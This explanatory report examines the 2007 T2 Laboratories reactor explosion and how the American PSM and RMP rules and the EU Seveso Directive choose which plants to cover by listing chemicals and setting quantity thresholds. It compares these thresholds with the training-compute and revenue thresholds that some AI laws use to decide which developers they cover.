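# Severe accidents at small chemical firms, and whether rules aimed at the largest AI developers leave a similar gap

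## What counts as a small chemical firm, and how do safety rules choose which plants to cover?

On 19 December 2007 a reactor exploded at T2 Laboratories, a chemical manufacturer with 12 employees in Jacksonville, Florida, and killed four people. The two main federal rules for preventing chemical disasters did not apply to the process. Some recent laws on artificial intelligence (AI) apply only to the largest developers, which raises the question of whether a small developer could also cause a disaster without being covered by the rules. The answer depends largely on what "small" means and how rules determine which plants they cover.

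### Staff, money and material

A chemical firm can be small in staff, revenue, or the quantity of hazardous material on its site, and its size by one measure is a poor guide to its size by the others. T2 had a tiny staff. But according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's investigation report, *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009), it made a gasoline additive in batches of thousands of pounds in a 2,450-gallon reactor, and the explosion had the force of about 1,400 pounds of TNT. A drug company with tens of thousands of employees may own a laboratory that keeps nothing more dangerous than a few gas cylinders.

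Businesses well outside chemical manufacturing also hold large stocks of dangerous material, and a few people can look after even a very large fuel tank. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) counted 11,059 sites covered by the EU's major-hazard law in 2022. The most common activities among them were power generation and supply (15%), fuel storage (11%) and wholesale and retail trade (9%).

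Ownership complicates things further, because a plant with ten workers may be an entire company or part of a multinational with its own safety department. *Accident Epidemiology and the RMP Rule* (Kleindorfer, Lowe and colleagues, 2007), a study of accident records from thousands of American sites, therefore treated a site's size, its hazardousness and its parent company's characteristics as separate factors. It measured hazardousness essentially by the stock of regulated chemicals on site relative to the legal thresholds. Separating these factors is useful because the quantity of material has a lot to do with how bad an accident can get, while staff and money have more to do with whether anyone sees it coming and can pay to prevent it. From here on, "small operator" means a firm with few staff and little capital that runs a hazardous process, whatever the size of the hazard.

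### How three rules decide coverage

In the United States, two agencies work to prevent chemical disasters. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, enforces the Process Safety Management standard (PSM). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs the Risk Management Program (RMP), which aims to protect people who live near a plant. As Kleindorfer and colleagues recount, both go back to the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments, which Congress passed after the 1984 Bhopal gas disaster and a 1989 explosion at a Phillips plant in Pasadena, Texas. The European Union's counterpart is the Seveso Directive, named after an Italian town that a chemical release contaminated with dioxin in 1976.

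A plant covered by PSM must analyse the hazards of its process, write down operating procedures, train its operators and review changes before it makes them. A plant covered by the RMP must send EPA a plan that includes its five-year accident history and an estimate of how far a worst-case release could travel.

Chlorine, a toxic gas used to disinfect water and as a raw material in chemical plants, is on all the lists. OSHA's *List of Highly Hazardous Chemicals, Toxics and Reactives (Mandatory)* sets its threshold quantity, the amount above which the rule applies, at 1,500 pounds. EPA's *List of Regulated Substances under the Risk Management Program* sets it at 2,500 pounds. Suppliers in the United States commonly deliver chlorine in "ton containers" of 2,000 pounds. A plant that connects one of these to its process comes under OSHA's PSM rule but not EPA's RMP rule. If it connects a second,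 it comes under both.

The same plant in Europe would still hold far too little chlorine to be covered. The European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), the current version of the Seveso Directive, sets two thresholds for chlorine. A site becomes a "lower-tier establishment" at 10 tonnes (twelve of those containers) and an "upper-tier" one at 25 tonnes (twenty-eight). Sites in both tiers must notify the authorities and write a major-accident prevention policy. Upper-tier sites must also produce a safety report identifying possible accident scenarios and showing that the operator has taken the necessary measures against them.

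The European thresholds for phosgene, another toxic gas, are also higher than the American ones. For methyl isocyanate, the European threshold is slightly above the PSM threshold but far below the RMP threshold. The Seveso figures here are converted from tonnes.

| Threshold in pounds | PSM | RMP | Seveso, lower tier | Seveso, upper tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | 1,500 | 2,500 | about 22,000 | about 55,100 |
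| Phosgene | 100 | 500 | about 660 | about 1,650 |
| Methyl isocyanate | 250 | 10,000 | none | about 330 |

A European site with 330 pounds of methyl isocyanate, the gas that escaped at Bhopal, goes straight to the upper tier, whereas an American site can hold thirty times as much before the RMP applies. Three sets of regulators chose very different thresholds for this chemical, so it would be a mistake to treat any one threshold as the point where danger begins.

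The rules also differ in what they add up. In the RMP the count is per process: under EPA's *Regulated Substances for Accidental Release Prevention*, a site crosses the threshold when the total quantity "contained in a process" exceeds it. Two stores of 2,000 pounds of chlorine, far enough apart that one release could not involve both, stay outside. The Seveso count takes in the whole site and the largest amount likely to be there at any one time. It also combines substances. An operator who holds less than the threshold of everything divides each quantity by its own threshold and adds the fractions, separately for health, physical and environmental hazards. If any of the sums reaches 1, the site is in. With 6 tonnes of chlorine (threshold 10) and 10 tonnes of bromine (threshold 20), the health sum is

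6/10 + 10/20 = 1.1

and the site is a lower-tier establishment, though neither chemical would have made it one alone.

The rules also differ in how they specify substances. The American rules mostly list them by name. EPA (1994) settled on 77 toxic substances, with thresholds from 500 to 20,000 pounds, and 63 flammable ones at 10,000 pounds each, together with certain explosives. PSM is a little broader. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), it also covers any process with 10,000 pounds or more of flammable gas, or of liquid with a flashpoint below 100°F, apart from exceptions such as fuel for heating the workplace. The Seveso Directive combines named substances with general categories. For instance, anything in the most acutely toxic class counts from 5 tonnes upward, even if the directive doesn't name it. The European Union's definition of "presence" also includes dangerous substances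 that could foreseeably form if the operator lost control of the process.

None of these tests depends on employees, revenue or capital. A two-person firm with twelve containers of chlorine is a lower-tier Seveso establishment, while a multinational with half a container is outside all three rules. A firm's size can affect how demanding its duties are, because the Directive requires a safety management system in proportion to the hazards and the complexity of the organisation.

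There is a decent case for choosing plants by the quantity of hazardous material they hold. An inspector can check it against delivery notes, and more material generally means a larger cloud or fire. European accident records seem to support this. The European Commission reports that most of the accidents published for 2019–2022 happened at upper-tier sites, which make up only 43% of covered sites. But the comparison is biased in favour of the thresholds, because whether an accident enters the database often depends on the quantity involved. Several of the 2022 releases listed in Wood's *Lower tier sites*, for example, qualified because they exceeded 5% of a threshold amount. The Directive also defines a major accident as one at an establishment it covers, so an explosion at a plant below the lower tier would not count, however many people it killed.

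### How a dangerous plant escapes prevention

A dangerous plant can lack effective preventive oversight for different reasons, and a remedy for one does not fix another.

A plant may fall outside the rules because its substance is not on the list. This happens most easily with reactive hazards, where chemicals that are stable in storage react violently under particular conditions. OSHA's list does contain some unstable substances, such as organic peroxides, but it is hard for a list of single chemicals to cover a danger that arises only when an operator mixes two of them and heats the result. The Chemical Safety Board reviewed 167 serious reactive incidents in the United States between January 1980 and June 2001, which killed 108 people. More than half involved chemicals that neither PSM nor the RMP covered, so lowering the thresholds would not have brought those chemicals under either rule.

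A plant can also fall outside the rules because it holds less of a listed substance than the threshold, and operators can arrange this deliberately. Kleindorfer and colleagues found that 15,145 facilities filed plans under the RMP in 1999–2000 and only 12,065 in 2004–2005, largely because owners had cut their stocks or diluted their solutions to get below the threshold. Many also switched to safer materials, as some waterworks did when they gave up chlorine gas. Regulators would welcome some of these changes. But a plant that goes from 2,600 pounds of chlorine to 2,400 no longer has any RMP duties, even though it has cut its chlorine by only about 8%. Kleindorfer and colleagues warn against reading the drop in filings as an equal drop in danger.

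In the remaining case, the rule covers the plant but has little effect, because no inspector comes or the operator does not comply. Kleindorfer and colleagues thought that some facilities that should have filed under the RMP may not have done so. They also found that operators varied a good deal in how they calculated the quantities on their sites, so an operator can end up outside the system by miscalculating. In Europe, the default inspection interval is one year for upper-tier sites and three years for lower-tier ones, unless the authority plans its visits using a systematic appraisal of the hazards. According to the European Commission, in 2019–2022 authorities inspected 65% of upper-tier sites at least annually and 86% of lower-tier sites at least every three years. Nine member states shut down a total of 67 establishments, 0.6% of all sites, over seriously deficient safety measures.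 European authorities therefore do enforce the rules at many sites, but coverage does not guarantee that a plant is safe.

A coverage gap is a hazardous activity to which no preventive safety rule applies. It arises only when a substance is unlisted or its quantity is below the threshold. Federal law also imposes a general duty on employers and site owners to guard against serious hazards, but it prescribes no particular steps and in practice tends to matter after an accident. Legislators can close a coverage gap by changing the list or the threshold. A plant that ignores a rule is an enforcement problem that requires inspectors, while an operator who has never heard of the rule probably needs advice.

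Much of the American evidence on these failures comes from the Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which Congress created in the same 1990 amendments and modeled on the board that investigates plane crashes. WTOP News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters* (2026) reports that the CSB has fewer than 50 employees and a budget of around $14 million, and has issued more than 1,000 recommendations. After an accident, OSHA and EPA mainly ask whether the company broke a rule, while the CSB asks why the accident happened, so it can investigate a plant that broke no rule because none applied. But it cannot regulate or fine companies. It recommended that OSHA and EPA extend their rules to more reactive hazards, and by its own account neither agency had fully done so by 2009.

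The White House wants to abolish the Chemical Safety Board, arguing that it duplicates the work of OSHA and EPA. Chemical Processing's *Congress Considers Drastic Budget Cuts to Chemical Safety Board* reported a proposal in the House of Representatives to cut the board's budget to about $8.2 million. A House committee then backed $14 million for fiscal year 2027, according to KIRO 7's *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board at risk of losing funding* (2026). That funding still needed approval from both chambers and the president's signature.

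### The equivalent of a threshold quantity in AI

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and usually one of the most expensive to make. To train it, a developer's computers adjust the model's parameters, often hundreds of billions of numbers, until its outputs fit a huge body of data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common estimate for language models is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data, so a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Lawmakers use training compute as a proxy for danger because there is no agreed way to measure danger directly, models with more training compute have generally been more capable, and a developer can calculate the figure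 before training starts. A frontier developer is a company that trains models above the compute threshold in a given law. This threshold serves much the same purpose as the RMP's 2,500-pound threshold for chlorine. However, several of the laws also reserve most of their duties for frontier developers with high revenue, while the coverage tests of PSM, the RMP and the Seveso Directive have no revenue criterion. Under those AI laws, two companies could train equally large models, and only the one with higher revenue would owe the full set of duties.

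## What happened at T2 Laboratories?

T2 Laboratories started in 1996 as a solvent-blending business in a Jacksonville warehouse. Its two owners, a chemist and a chemical engineer, sold solvents to the printing industry. They also blended methylcyclopentadienyl manganese tricarbonyl (MCMT), a gasoline additive that raises the octane rating, but did not yet make it. In 1998 the president of a fuel-additive distributor asked them to consider manufacturing it. Neither owner had worked with reactive processes, and they took two years to agree.

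Almost all the public evidence about what followed comes from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, whose investigators collected pieces of the reactor and re-ran T2's recipe in a laboratory. The board's *T2 Laboratories Explosion and Fire* (2009), the transcript of a public meeting where the investigators presented their findings, contains much that is not in the investigation report. The fire destroyed T2's documents on its later batches, and the owner who had designed the emergency vent died in the explosion.

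### From old patents to a full-size plant

The Ethyl Corporation had developed MCMT in the late 1950s, and T2's chemist worked out his process from patents, most of them from that period. These contained almost nothing about what might go wrong during production, because a patent only has to explain how to make the product.

Between 2000 and 2001 the chemist ran about 110 test batches in a one-litre glass reactor, to establish the chemistry and see how much product he could get. He reported that he never saw the mixture heat up violently. The reactor sometimes needed heating but never cooling, and the temperature never went above 380°F.

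T2 then went straight from one litre to 2,450 gallons, with no pilot plant in between. Several investors, including the distributor, helped pay for the full-size plant, but money was short and T2 bought used equipment. The reactor dated from 1962 and was designed for internal pressures of up to 1,200 pounds per square inch (psi). The specialist firm that refurbished and tested it for T2 lowered the rating to 600 psi. A new reactor with the same rating would probably have burst too, because investigators estimated that the used one held until the pressure reached about 5,000 psi.

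T2 also hired consulting engineers, one of whom saw the need for a hazard and operability study, in which a team goes through a process piece by piece and asks what would happen if, say, a flow stopped or a temperature rose too far. The Chemical Safety Board found no evidence that T2 ever did the study. The Board thought a thorough study would probably have led T2 to do more laboratory tests of how the reaction behaved when it got too hot, and would have exposed the limits of the cooling and the emergency vent.

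T2 made its first full-size batch on 9 January 2004, and the mixture gave off heat the owners had not expected. They added cooling to that step of the process, changed the recipe and tried again. Batch 5 ran out of control for a time, and Batch 10 overheated less badly. Each time, the operators brought the temperature down with cooling water. T2 changed the recipe in each of the first ten batches and never repeated a batch to isolate the problem. The yield varied from nothing saleable to about 70%, a good result by the standard of the laboratory tests. On 24 May 2004, after Batch 11, the engineer wrote to the investors that the plant had started up successfully.

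In July 2005, at Batch 42, T2 increased the batch size by a third. The investigators found no record of any hazard analysis for the change. The fire burned much of the later paperwork, so the missing record is weaker evidence than it would normally be, but it is consistent with how T2 had handled the earlier batches. By December 2007 demand had grown and the plant was making three batches a week, each taking about 48 hours.

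Robert Hall, who led the investigation, compared T2's early batches with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. NASA had seen seals fail on earlier flights, but the shuttle had come back each time, so NASA launched again. T2's reactor had also survived its early batches. EPA's *How to Prevent Runaway Reactions* (1999), written after an explosion at a resin plant in Ohio, had already advised companies to analyse their near misses because very few accidents happen without warning. T2's near misses showed the owners that cooling water could rescue an overheating batch, but not what would happen if the water did not come.

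### Why the reaction could outrun the cooling

T2 made MCMT in three steps, all in the same reactor, and the accident happened during the first. An operator pumped in a hydrocarbon called methylcyclopentadiene and a solvent called diglyme. A colleague then dropped blocks of sodium, a soft metal that reacts violently with water, through a valve on top of the reactor. When the sodium melted, it reacted with the hydrocarbon and gave off hydrogen gas and a lot of heat. (In the later steps T2 added manganese chloride and then carbon monoxide.)

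The temperatures that mattered were close together:

| Temperature | What happened in the first step |
|---|---|
| 210°F (99°C) | The sodium had melted, and the operator started the mixer |
| 300°F (149°C) | The operator turned off the heating, and the reaction went on warming the mixture by itself |
| About 350°F (177°C) | In the investigators' tests, the intended reaction released its heat |
| 360°F (182°C) | The operator started the cooling |
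| 380°F (193°C) | The laboratory test batches had never gone above this point |
| 390°F (199°C) | Above this point, sodium reacted with the diglyme solvent |

The plant normally ran within 30 or 40°F of the temperature that would start a reaction its owners apparently knew nothing about. They depended on the cooling to keep it from getting hotter.

A reaction that produces heat stays under control as long as the heat escapes as fast as it appears. The difficulty is that the two rates respond differently to temperature. The Health and Safety Executive's *Chemical reaction hazards and the risk of thermal runaway* (2014), a leaflet from Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives the usual rule of thumb that a reaction's speed, and with it the heat it produces, doubles with every 10°C. The reason is that molecules need a certain minimum energy to react, and a small rise in temperature greatly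 increases the number that have it. Heat production therefore grows roughly exponentially. Cooling grows only in a straight line, because heat passes through the reactor wall in proportion to the difference in temperature between the two sides:

heat produced ∝ 2^(T/10)

heat removed ∝ T − T(coolant)

with temperatures in °C.

T2's own temperatures show how quickly the two diverge. Suppose the mixture warms from 177°C to 199°C (350°F to 390°F) while the water in the cooling jacket boils at 100°C. Heat production rises by a factor of

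2^(22/10) ≈ 4.6

while heat removal rises by a factor of

(199 − 100)/(177 − 100) = 99/77 ≈ 1.3

A cooling system that exactly kept pace with the reaction at 350°F would then have to remove about three and a half times as much heat as it could. This estimate is rough because the rule of thumb is approximate, a reaction slows as its ingredients run out, and boiling water does not follow the straight line exactly. But it shows why a delay in cooling is so dangerous, since water that would have been enough at 350°F may be too little a few minutes later.

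The size of the vessel made this worse. The heat that a reaction produces depends on the volume of the mixture, whereas the heat it can lose depends on the area of the wall around it. T2's reactor held 2,450 gallons, or about 9,270 litres. If it had been an exact enlargement of a one-litre vessel, it would have been about 21 times as tall and 21 times as wide, because 21 × 21 × 21 ≈ 9,270. Its wall area would have been 21 × 21 = 441 times as large. For each litre of mixture, it would therefore have had

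441/9,270 ≈ 1/21

of the wall area.

Suppose the one-litre reactor could lose all of the reaction's heat when its contents were 5°C warmer than the surroundings. Nobody would notice anything unusual, and the reactor might even need a heater to keep it warm. The enlarged version would need a difference of 21 × 5 = 105°C to lose the same heat per litre.

This calculation is idealised. T2's steel reactor was not an enlarged copy of the glass one, neither vessel was necessarily full, and the cooling jacket covered only the lower three quarters of the reactor. Boiling water also absorbs far more heat than the air around a flask. The real ratio could have been higher or lower than 1/21, but the calculation explains why a reaction that needed no cooling in 110 small batches could overheat in the first big one.

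It also shows why more tests of the same kind would have helped T2 little. The chemist could have run another hundred batches in the same flask at the same temperatures and seen nothing alarming.

### The reaction above 390°F

The investigators tested the mixture in cells that lose very little heat, so a small sample behaves much like the contents of a large reactor. The larger of the two types held 116 millilitres, about a third of a soda can. They put about 50 grams of material in it, mixed in T2's proportions, and sealed it in four of their twelve tests.

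Two of the sealed cells contained T2's normal recipe, and both burst. The temperature first rose gradually as the sodium reacted with the hydrocarbon. Above 390°F a more energetic reaction began, and at its peak the pressure rose by about 32,000 psi a minute and the temperature by 2,340°F a minute. To find out which ingredients were responsible, the investigators left out the hydrocarbon and heated only sodium and diglyme. One of these cells leaked and the other burst. Diglyme, the solvent T2 ran the reaction in, was itself reacting with the sodium.

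*Safety Module 1* (Willey, Cutlip and Fogler, 2021), an exercise for engineering students, describes how the two reactions in the reactor fed into each other. As the intended reaction sped up, it produced hydrogen faster than a one-inch vent line could release it, so the pressure rose along with the temperature. Then the solvent began to break down and produced still more hydrogen. *Kinetic Modeling of the Reactions Involved in the T2 Explosion* (2011), a conference paper, found that a model with two successive reactions fit the board's test data well. That supports the board's interpretation of its tests, though it is not an independent measurement.

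A 1960 patent on the Chemical Safety Board's list already suggested that sodium and diglyme react at slightly above T2's normal temperature, so Willey and colleagues go too far in calling the solvent reaction "previously unknown". The ACS GCI Pharmaceutical Roundtable's *Further Analysis of the T2 Incident & Recommended Reading*, a training page for chemists in the drug industry, notes that diglyme is known to decompose at around 200°C in the presence of strong bases. It also gives a general rule that batch reactors should stay at least 100°C below the temperature at which a dangerous reaction starts. T2's margin was about 22°C by the board's figures.

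Following that rule would have capped the temperature at about 100°C, which is barely enough to melt sodium, so T2 would probably have had to find another solvent. T2 also loaded all the ingredients at the start. The Health and Safety Executive recommends feeding one in gradually where possible, so that less unreacted material is in the vessel at any one time. If T2's mixture overheated, the operator could not slow the reaction by shutting off the sodium, because all of it was already in the vessel.

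### How the cooling and the emergency vent failed

The investigators considered several explanations for the runaway reaction. Contamination was unlikely because T2 had already used raw materials from the same shipments in successful batches. Too much sodium would have sped up the reaction, but the operators loaded a standard pallet of four drums each time. The heating system could not have caused the runaway because the cooling system had more than ten times its capacity. The remaining explanation was insufficient cooling, and survivors remembered that the operator had reported a cooling problem shortly before the explosion.

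The cooling system was simple. City water entered a jacket around the reactor from below, boiled, and left as steam through an open pipe at the top. Many things could stop it, and any one of them would have been enough:

- The supply valve could stick shut, or the drain valve could stick open.
- The compressed-air system that moved both valves could fail.
- Something could block the supply pipe.
- Minerals from the water could build up in the jacket and slow the flow of heat.
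- A faulty temperature reading could mislead the controls.

Engineers call these single-point failures. Nobody knows which one occurred on the day. Employees told the Chemical Safety Board that T2 ran cooling system parts until they broke and did no preventive maintenance, and the drain valve had already failed at least once during production. At the public meeting, an audience member pointed out that Jacksonville's water is very hard and asked whether T2 had ever cleaned the jacket. Hall had no evidence either way, because the explosion could have knocked off any mineral deposits.

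A tank on the site held more water, but no pipe connected it to the jacket. Someone would have had to attach hoses by hand while the reaction was running away. A proper backup would have needed its own line into the jacket, its own automatic valve and a pump. Under an earlier version of T2's written procedures, operators were to open the water supply and a bypass valve fully if cooling failed, but the version in use in December 2007 had no instructions for that emergency.

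The last protection was a rupture disk, a metal plate that bursts at a chosen pressure and opens a vent before the vessel gives way. T2's disk sat in a four-inch pipe and was set to burst at 400 psi. As far as the investigators could establish from interviews, the engineer chose its size and pressure based on the hydrogen the process normally produced, the strength of the vessel and the pressures T2 wanted for all three steps. They found no sign that he had considered a runaway reaction.

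The board calculated that a disk set to burst at 400 psi, whatever its size, would have been unlikely to save the reactor once the solvent reaction had started. A disk about the same size as T2's but set to burst at 75 psi probably would have saved it. Liquids boil at lower temperatures when the pressure is lower, so an early release would have let the hydrocarbon and the solvent boil off during the intended reaction. The boiling would have carried away heat, and the escaping vapour would have taken some of the reactants with it, so the mixture would probably never have become hot enough for the solvent reaction.

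Changing the disk might have been harder than it sounds. T2 normally held the first step at 50 psi, well below 75, but it used the same reactor for the third step, when it bubbled carbon monoxide through the mixture under pressure. If that step needed more than 75 psi, a single low-pressure disk would have burst during normal operation. The hot vapour could also have caught fire outside the vessel. Still, T2 would have had a far better chance with a fire at the vent than with an exploding reactor.

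### The last ten minutes

Batch 175 began at about 7:30 on the morning of 19 December 2007. The operator started heating the mixture at around 11:00, and nothing seemed wrong for about two hours. Shortly after 1:00, the temperature rose past the point where the cooling should have controlled it.

At 1:23 the operator had a colleague phone the owners to report a cooling problem and ask them to come back to the plant. When they arrived, the chemist went to look for the plant mechanic, and the engineer went to the control room and then to the reactor. The engineer met a worker going to find out why several alarms were sounding, told him he thought there would be a fire, and motioned the employees to get away. Then he went back to the control room, a concrete building 50 feet from the reactor.

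The rupture disk burst at 400 psi. People at neighbouring businesses saw vapour shooting from the top of the reactor and heard a noise like a jet engine. The investigators estimated that the reactor itself burst less than ten seconds later, at 1:33. That fits their measurements from the sealed test cells, where the pressure rose by more than 500 psi a second. At that rate, it takes about nine seconds to go from 400 psi to 5,000.

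The reactor held more than six tons of material, which mixed with the air and ignited. The board estimated from the damage to buildings that the blast was equivalent to about 1,400 pounds of TNT. People felt it in downtown Jacksonville, 15 miles away. An infrared camera several miles away recorded pieces of sodium twinkling in the air after the blast as they fell and reacted with moisture.

The engineer and the operator died in the control room, and two other workers died while leaving the reactor area. Claims Journal (2008) named the dead as co-owner Robert Scott Gallagher, 49, Charles Budds Bolchoz, 48, Parish Lamar Ashley, 36, and Karey Renard Henry, 35. The chemist happened to be behind a shipping container, which sheltered him from the blast. He had a heart attack but survived. Everyone on the site was killed or injured, including a truck driver making a delivery.

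Of the 32 people injured, 27 were at nine nearby businesses, where the blast threw glass, office furniture and pieces of wall at them. A 2,000-pound piece of the reactor, three inches thick, bent a railway track and hit a building about 400 feet away. Two steel columns flew about 1,000 feet in opposite directions along the road. The explosion damaged 32 structures, and the city condemned buildings belonging to four of the neighbouring businesses. One of those businesses, a trucking company, never reopened.

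The accident could easily have been worse. The explosion destroyed the trucking company's office trailer, 250 feet from the reactor, but the staff had gone home shortly before because of the coming holiday.

About 90 firefighters spent hours putting out burning solvents. They had not known what T2 was making, but none of them was hurt. The fire department had inspected the plant and practised for a sodium emergency, but T2's annual reports to local emergency planners did not mention MCMT, which is very toxic to inhale or touch. The consultant who prepared those reports had worked from a list of raw materials and did not know that T2 was producing a toxic chemical. The firefighters got their safety information from data sheets on T2's website and wore breathing equipment and full protective clothing. Toxic residue kept investigators away from the centre of the site for five weeks.

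### The root cause, and why the board turned to universities

The Chemical Safety Board concluded that the root cause was T2's failure to recognise the hazard of a runaway reaction. It listed the cooling system's lack of a backup and the inadequate emergency vent as contributing causes. That ranking makes sense because a firm that doesn't know about a hazard has no reason to pay for protection against it.

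T2's owners seem to have been unaware of the solvent reaction, but they had several good reasons to look for something of the kind. The strongest evidence that they didn't know is what the engineer did in his last minutes. He expected a fire, warned the others, and then walked back to a room 50 feet from the reactor, which he would hardly have done if he had known the vessel could explode. Hall also told the board that T2 had spent money to protect itself against the hazards it did know about. But T2 waited for cooling parts to break before replacing them, and it never followed up its own consultant's advice to study the hazards.

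The danger would not have been especially hard to find. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board transcript, about six laboratories in the United States offered the necessary tests commercially. The board spent about $125,000 on its own testing, which included help from some of the country's leading experts. A bill near that size would have been a strain for a firm that was buying used equipment to save money. But the tests needed only a few dozen grams of material, and they revealed the danger quickly.

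Afton, the successor to the Ethyl Corporation and the only other U.S. producer of MCMT, told the investigators that it was fully aware of how the mixture behaved. The board found no publicly known accident with the chemical at Afton, but it did not investigate the company, so it couldn't say how Afton kept the process safe. Apart from the patents, the investigators found little published information on making MCMT and none specifically on its reactive hazards. A newcomer like T2 therefore had to discover for itself a danger that a larger competitor already knew about.

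General warnings about runaway reactions were much easier to find. The British leaflet on thermal runaway is aimed at small and medium-sized chemical companies and suggests hiring a test house if a firm can't afford its own equipment. The Health and Safety Executive lists an edition from 1997, ten years before the explosion. Anyone who had read it would have known to worry about moving a reaction from a flask to a large reactor. There is no sign that T2's owners had seen it or anything similar.

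This is largely why the board addressed its recommendations to the organizations that decide what engineers learn. It asked the American Institute of Chemical Engineers and the Accreditation Board for Engineering and Technology, which accredits American engineering degrees, to add awareness of reactive hazards to the requirements for a bachelor's degree in chemical engineering. It also asked the institute to tell its student members about a free certificate course in process safety. The board approved the report unanimously, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Finds T2 Laboratories Explosion Caused by Failure of Cooling System* (2009).

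In a 2006 survey of 180 American chemical engineering departments, only 11% required undergraduates to study process safety, and another 13% offered it as an option. T2's engineer had been active on a board that advised his old university on its chemical engineering curriculum. T2's plant manager and two operators who joined in 2006 were also chemical engineers, yet none of the employees realized that the reactor could explode.

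Another reason Hall gave the board was that the investigators had seen several small entrepreneurial companies develop dangerous reactive processes without recognising the hazard, and that the regulations typically didn't cover such companies. The board had already made recommendations to regulators, industry bodies and large chemical companies, and was looking for a way to reach the small ones. The founders of a new firm have probably been to university, even if the firm doesn't belong to a trade association and has never met a safety inspector.

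As a response to this accident, though, the recommendation has some weaknesses. It covers chemical engineering degrees, but the person who ran T2's 110 test batches was a chemist. It also does nothing for people who have already graduated, and more knowledge doesn't help much if nobody acts on it. Before the plant made its first batch, T2's consultant had already pointed out the need for a hazard study.

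At the public meeting, audience member Wess Wheeler agreed with the focus on education but also asked for a rule requiring companies to document a working backup system before a plant like T2's could start production. Hall answered that backup systems were already part of accepted engineering practice, which OSHA incorporates in its regulations. John Bresland, the board's chairman, pointed to the board's earlier recommendation to OSHA on reactive chemicals, which was still open after seven years. Neither answer offered much protection against a similar accident, because OSHA's process safety rule had not covered the step that exploded.

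## Why did the main federal safety rules not apply to T2's reactor?

T2's reactor fell outside both main federal rules because of the chemicals in it, not because of the company's size.

### T2's status under each rule

According to the Chemical Safety Board, T2 neither used nor stored any chemical listed in OSHA's Process Safety Management (PSM) standard. The standard also covers large quantities of flammable gas or liquid. The reactor held more than 12,000 pounds of material, so T2 would probably have exceeded the 10,000-pound threshold if the mixture had counted as a flammable liquid. OSHA tested a mixture of the chemicals from the first step, during which the explosion occurred, and found that it did not qualify as one.

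OSHA defined a flammable liquid as one with a flashpoint below 100°F. The flashpoint is the lowest temperature at which a liquid gives off enough vapour for a spark to ignite it. A mixture did not count as flammable if ingredients with flashpoints of 100°F or more made up at least 99% of its volume. This test is reasonable for a drum of solvent in a warehouse, where the worry is a stray spark, but it has little bearing on a closed reactor at 350°F, where the contents are already far hotter than 100°F and the danger comes from the heat of the reaction.

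T2 did not use or produce any substance on EPA's RMP list, so it did not have to register with EPA or submit a risk management plan.

The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act did apply. It requires companies to tell state and local emergency planners each year which "extremely hazardous substances" they hold. MCMT was the only one of T2's chemicals on that list. T2 made thousands of pounds of it per batch and stored thousands more before shipment, but left it out of its reports. Even complete reports would not have revealed the explosion hazard, because the law covers the names and quantities of chemicals, not how they react when heated together.

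The consultant who prepared the reports specialised in environmental rules. He gave T2 a short list of OSHA requirements that probably applied, such as protective equipment and employee training, and advised it to hire someone who knew OSHA's regulations. There is no record that T2 did. But even a good OSHA specialist would have told the owners that PSM did not cover the first step of their process.

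A large company running T2's recipe in the same reactor would also have been outside both rules, but it might still have been better protected. The Chemical Safety Board (2022) told OSHA that the companies with the strongest safety cultures apply PSM to most of their operations, to avoid running several safety systems on one site. A company with ten covered processes already employs people who lead hazard studies, so an eleventh study takes relatively little extra work, whereas T2 would have had to start from nothing.

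### The 2002 study of reactive accidents

The Chemical Safety Board had identified this gap five years before the explosion. After a runaway reaction injured nine workers at a Morton International dye plant in Paterson, New Jersey, in 1998, the board decided to study reactive accidents as a group. It published the study as *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002), the source of the 167 incidents mentioned earlier.

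Staff searched more than 40 sources, including government databases, technical journals and news reports. They looked for sudden, uncontrolled reactions since 1980 that caused deaths, injuries, major property damage, pollution or an evacuation. They left out transport, pipelines, laboratories, mining, explosives factories, military sites and ordinary fires. All 108 deaths occurred in 48 of the incidents. The deadliest, at an ARCO Chemical plant in Channelview, Texas, in 1990, killed 17.

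Runaway reactions like T2's accounted for 35% of the incidents, and contact between incompatible chemicals accounted for another 36%. Only a quarter of the incidents involved a reactor, and the rest involved equipment such as storage tanks, drums, mixers and dryers. About 30% of the incidents took place outside chemical manufacturing.

The board then checked whether each rule covered the chemicals involved:

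| Share of the 167 incidents | PSM | RMP |
|---|---|---|
| Rule covered the chemicals | 30% | 20% |
| Rule did not cover the chemicals | 50% | 60% |
| Could not be determined | 20% | 20% |

These figures show how often the incidents involved listed chemicals, not how well the rules worked. The board included incidents from before OSHA issued PSM in 1992 and checked them against the rule anyway. It also usually did not know how much of a chemical the plant held. Some "covered" incidents may have involved quantities below the threshold, so the true coverage could have been lower.

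The board acknowledged that its data were weak. No agency kept a register of reactive accidents. OSHA's inspection database contained 70% of the incidents but did not identify any of them as reactive, and companies had reported to EPA only a quarter of those that happened between June 1994 and June 1999. The board called its collection a sample and did not try to calculate accident rates or trends. The study still shows that much of the known harm came from chemicals the rules did not cover. It cannot show that plants outside the rules were more dangerous than plants inside them, because the board had no count of reactive processes that had run safely.

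Information about causes was available for only 37 incidents. In more than 60% of those, the company had failed to identify or properly evaluate the hazard. The lead investigator, John Murphy, said in Oil & Gas Journal's *2-year staff investigation points to gaps in OSHA and industry standards* that public literature had described the hazard in at least 90% of the accidents. This strengthens the case for a rule, since most operators would have found the danger if they had been required to look for it. T2 would have had more difficulty, because little had been published about MCMT.

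### Why lists of chemicals miss reactive hazards

Congress had told OSHA to cover "highly reactive" substances. OSHA chose them using ratings from the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private standards body. The NFPA rates a chemical's instability from 0, for one that is normally stable even in a fire, to 4, for one that can readily detonate at normal temperature and pressure. OSHA listed the chemicals rated 3 or 4 in the 1975 edition, and these made up 38 of the 137 entries on its list.

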